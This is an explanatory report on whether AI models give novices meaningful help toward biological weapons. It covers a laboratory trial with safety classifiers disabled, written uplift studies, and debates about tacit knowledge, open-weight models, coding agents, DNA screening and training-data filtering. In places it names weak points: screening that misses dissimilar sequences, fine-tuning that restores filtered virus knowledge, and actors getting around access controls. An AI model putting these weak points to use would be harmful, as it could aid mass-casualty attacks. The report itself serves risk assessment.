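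The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while AI tools were blocked for the rest. The models included Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, so the trial tested one of the reference systems directly, but it did not include ChatGPT Agent.

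Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Three core tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. The table combines the main result with the task-by-task rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

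| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people using only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four using AI. Biologists and skilled forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to do so. They overestimated both groups' success and predicted a large advantage for AI that did not appear.

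With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task at 1.42 times the rate of people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. AI models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further through them, but rarely to finish them.

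In 2025, Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, had proposed a threshold of an extra 10% of novices succeeding. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, the top of the main interval corresponds to about 17% of the AI group finishing, an increase of almost 11 points. The pooled model's upper limit for the core tasks, 2.35 times, corresponds to an increase of 9 points. The trial therefore makes it unlikely, though only narrowly, that mid-2025 models had reached the threshold for students doing simplified tasks.

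Success was also concentrated in a few people. At least 6.6% of the internet group and at least 5.2% of the AI group managed both DNA assembly and producing the virus, compared with the roughly 2% and 3% expected if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. A few able beginners completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, including five who had no AI. Group averages may be the wrong measure of a danger that might come from one unusually capable person.

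### Much larger gains on paper

Results on written tasks were different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They found that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

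On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31%. These novice scores come mainly from ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training did the long coding tasks, usually one each. Only 11% of all participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

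Two results limit what forecasters can infer from the gains. When Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for a long virology design task, people with AI averaged 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Much of the models' help on other tasks may therefore have been in finding the right source. Novices also scored lower with AI than the best model did alone, at 25.3% against 49.2% on molecular biology. A benchmark score measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question, so a downloadable model that matches o3 on the VCT will not make its users as capable as o3.

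Written trials from the GPT-4 period found little effect. An OpenAI study of 50 biology PhDs and 50 students showed small gains on a ten-point scale that were not statistically significant. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant improvement in attack plans in 2024. In a RAND paper of December 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded that current models do raise the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) compares this with the 2024 result and cautions that the studies used different methods and measured different outcomes. Later written trials, including the planning trial behind Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, have mostly shown clear gains.

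Models also help people with more training. Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists did almost twice as well at a written virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, trained biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of this literature, concludes that models provide uplift, but mainly in digital work.

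### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The usual explanation for the difference between results on written tests and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to write down. A better model might not help the novices much if they failed because they lacked this knowledge, but it would help if the problem was bad advice from the models.

A reanalysis published in November 2026 supports the second explanation more than the trial's first report did. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, a step that needs no manual skill.

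Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of these 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench among people who could have succeeded was 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies.

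If better advice had led all 60 people to the right approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who avoided the models' mistakes may have been more capable. But if it were correct, the only task on which AI users did worse would instead have shown one of the largest gains in the trial.

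Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) is a harder test of the same skill. It asks models for complete DNA assembly plans that a laboratory could carry out, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, produced an acceptable protocol only 27% of the time. With ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36. An experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch most of the errors that ruined the plans, but a novice is least able to pick the good plan out of ten.

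SecureBio staff think that others exaggerate the obstacle posed by manual skills. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Liquid handling and sterile technique take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

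The trial supports part of this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor. But 94% of the novices failed to complete the core sequence in 156 hours, even with all the equipment at hand. An attacker working in secret would also lack the teachers that students have. Jia and colleagues' examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not that most could learn it alone.

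### What a match implies

Some people conclude from the laboratory results that the companies set their thresholds early and that an open-weight model that matches theirs changes little. Anthropic and OpenAI had acted only as a precaution, and when 77 novices used Opus 4 and its rivals for eight weeks with the classifiers off, they finished the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. These people reason that a downloadable model of the same ability should give about the same help. Reflection AI's small planning study, in which most people scored zero even with 2026 open-weight models, supports the same conclusion.

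Others answer that the trial made the existing barriers look stronger than they are. Its participants worked only during study hours, for hourly pay and a completion bonus. They could not ask anyone for help online, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A determined attacker would spend longer, and people have become more practised with AI since 2025. However, the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project or hide it. Within the AI group, heavier users did no better at growing cells, so practice with the models may matter less than it seems.

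The trial's small size is a more serious problem for the reassuring view. Greenblatt's estimate requires an added chance of only a fraction of a percent per year across the whole population. Even if none of 77 people had completed a task, the true success rate could still have been close to 4%, and no trial of this kind can rule out success by one exceptional person. People who hold the reassuring view can reply that this is true of any technology, and that anyone who wants restrictions whenever a rare catastrophe is conceivable must also explain why search engines, which were enough for five people in the trial, do not need them. This reply somewhat weakens the case for treating the trial as evidence of danger, but it does not make the trial evidence of safety.

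There is also a dispute about whether novices were the right people to test. Experts ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they should benefit from a capable model first. By the time a trial shows that beginners succeed, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. Past attacks also point to trained people more than to lone amateurs: the Aum Shinrikyo cult had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. As of mid-2026, nobody had published a controlled laboratory trial with experienced people.

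Defenders of the focus on novices argue that novices who want to cause mass deaths far outnumber experts who do. If one person in a million wanted to kill on that scale, the United States would have about 300 such people without biology training, but most likely none among its 200,000 or so biology PhDs. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but people without biology training do vastly outnumber biology PhDs. Anthropic also later judged that models at the level of Opus 4 had been well below its threshold for helping sophisticated users, which suggests that the risk of helping experts begins with stronger models.

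Timing also weakens the reassuring view. Hong and colleagues tested Opus 4 as it was in the summer of 2025, with the errors typical of its generation. The open-weight models that matched its VCT score came out in 2026 and may differ from it in other abilities. Kimi K3 scores well above Opus 4 in general ability and can carry out long software tasks, so it may be better at choosing DNA fragments even if the two would tie on virology questions. Active Site calls its result a snapshot and wants to repeat the trial regularly. Until someone repeats it with a 2026 open-weight model, the most defensible position is probably that a model exactly equal to Opus 4 adds modestly to what a novice can do, and that the models people can now download may add more.

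### Agents, DNA orders and filtered data

Several things besides a model's biology score affect how dangerous it is, and some have changed since 2025. One is the software it can use. Specialised models trained on proteins and genomes used to require an expert to run. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, point to evidence that general-purpose models acting as agents can now operate these tools, and expect the agents to get better at modifying and building them. Many of the tools are free to download. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the leading tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A general model's programming skill may therefore matter as much as its knowledge of virology, but the VCT does not measure programming.

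Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *Nature* on a laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people had built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and that its demonstrations did not involve living cells. The demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. Few attackers could build such a facility, and a facility that rents out its services can check its customers.

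Someone building a virus from its sequence will usually have to order synthetic DNA or make it. Suppliers that screen orders and verify customers can stop a project however good the attacker's model is. Greenblatt thought that greatly improved screening could remove most of the risk from models at this level. But much screening checks for similarity to known hazardous sequences, and AI design tools can produce dissimilar sequences that function in the same way. This weakness mostly helps skilled attackers. A novice following a model's advice to copy a known virus would be ordering sequences that screening is designed to recognise, though benchtop DNA synthesisers may let some people avoid suppliers altogether.

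Greenblatt guessed that leaving hazardous biology out of open models' training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Tests on a genome model suggest that this protection is fragile. The model's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training it further. Righetti and colleagues then found that a coding agent let an experienced AI engineer with no background in biology do something similar in a weekend. The improvement on viruses held back for testing was not statistically significant, and they considered the resulting risk low because better models were already public. But a filter that relies on retraining being difficult will protect less as coding agents improve, and Righetti and colleagues put more hope in DNA screening and in restricting access to new, especially dangerous datasets.

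### No known attack by December 2026

By early December 2026, investigators had not publicly traced any biological attack to help from an AI model, open-weight or closed. In mid-October, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated a major AI-enabled attack, whether biological, chemical or digital, as a future event.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic connected the cases with "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls. Such actors are unlike the lone novice whom the 2025 safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic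 acknowledged that the same research can have legitimate aims, and it did not take the cases as a sign of imminent threats that Claude had made possible.

Anthropic could find those cases only because it runs Claude itself, so the lack of reported cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence about how often people try. The lack of an attack is also weak evidence, because even if the chance of an epidemic were 13% a year, the top of Righetti's range, the chance of having none from April to December 2026 would have been about 90%.
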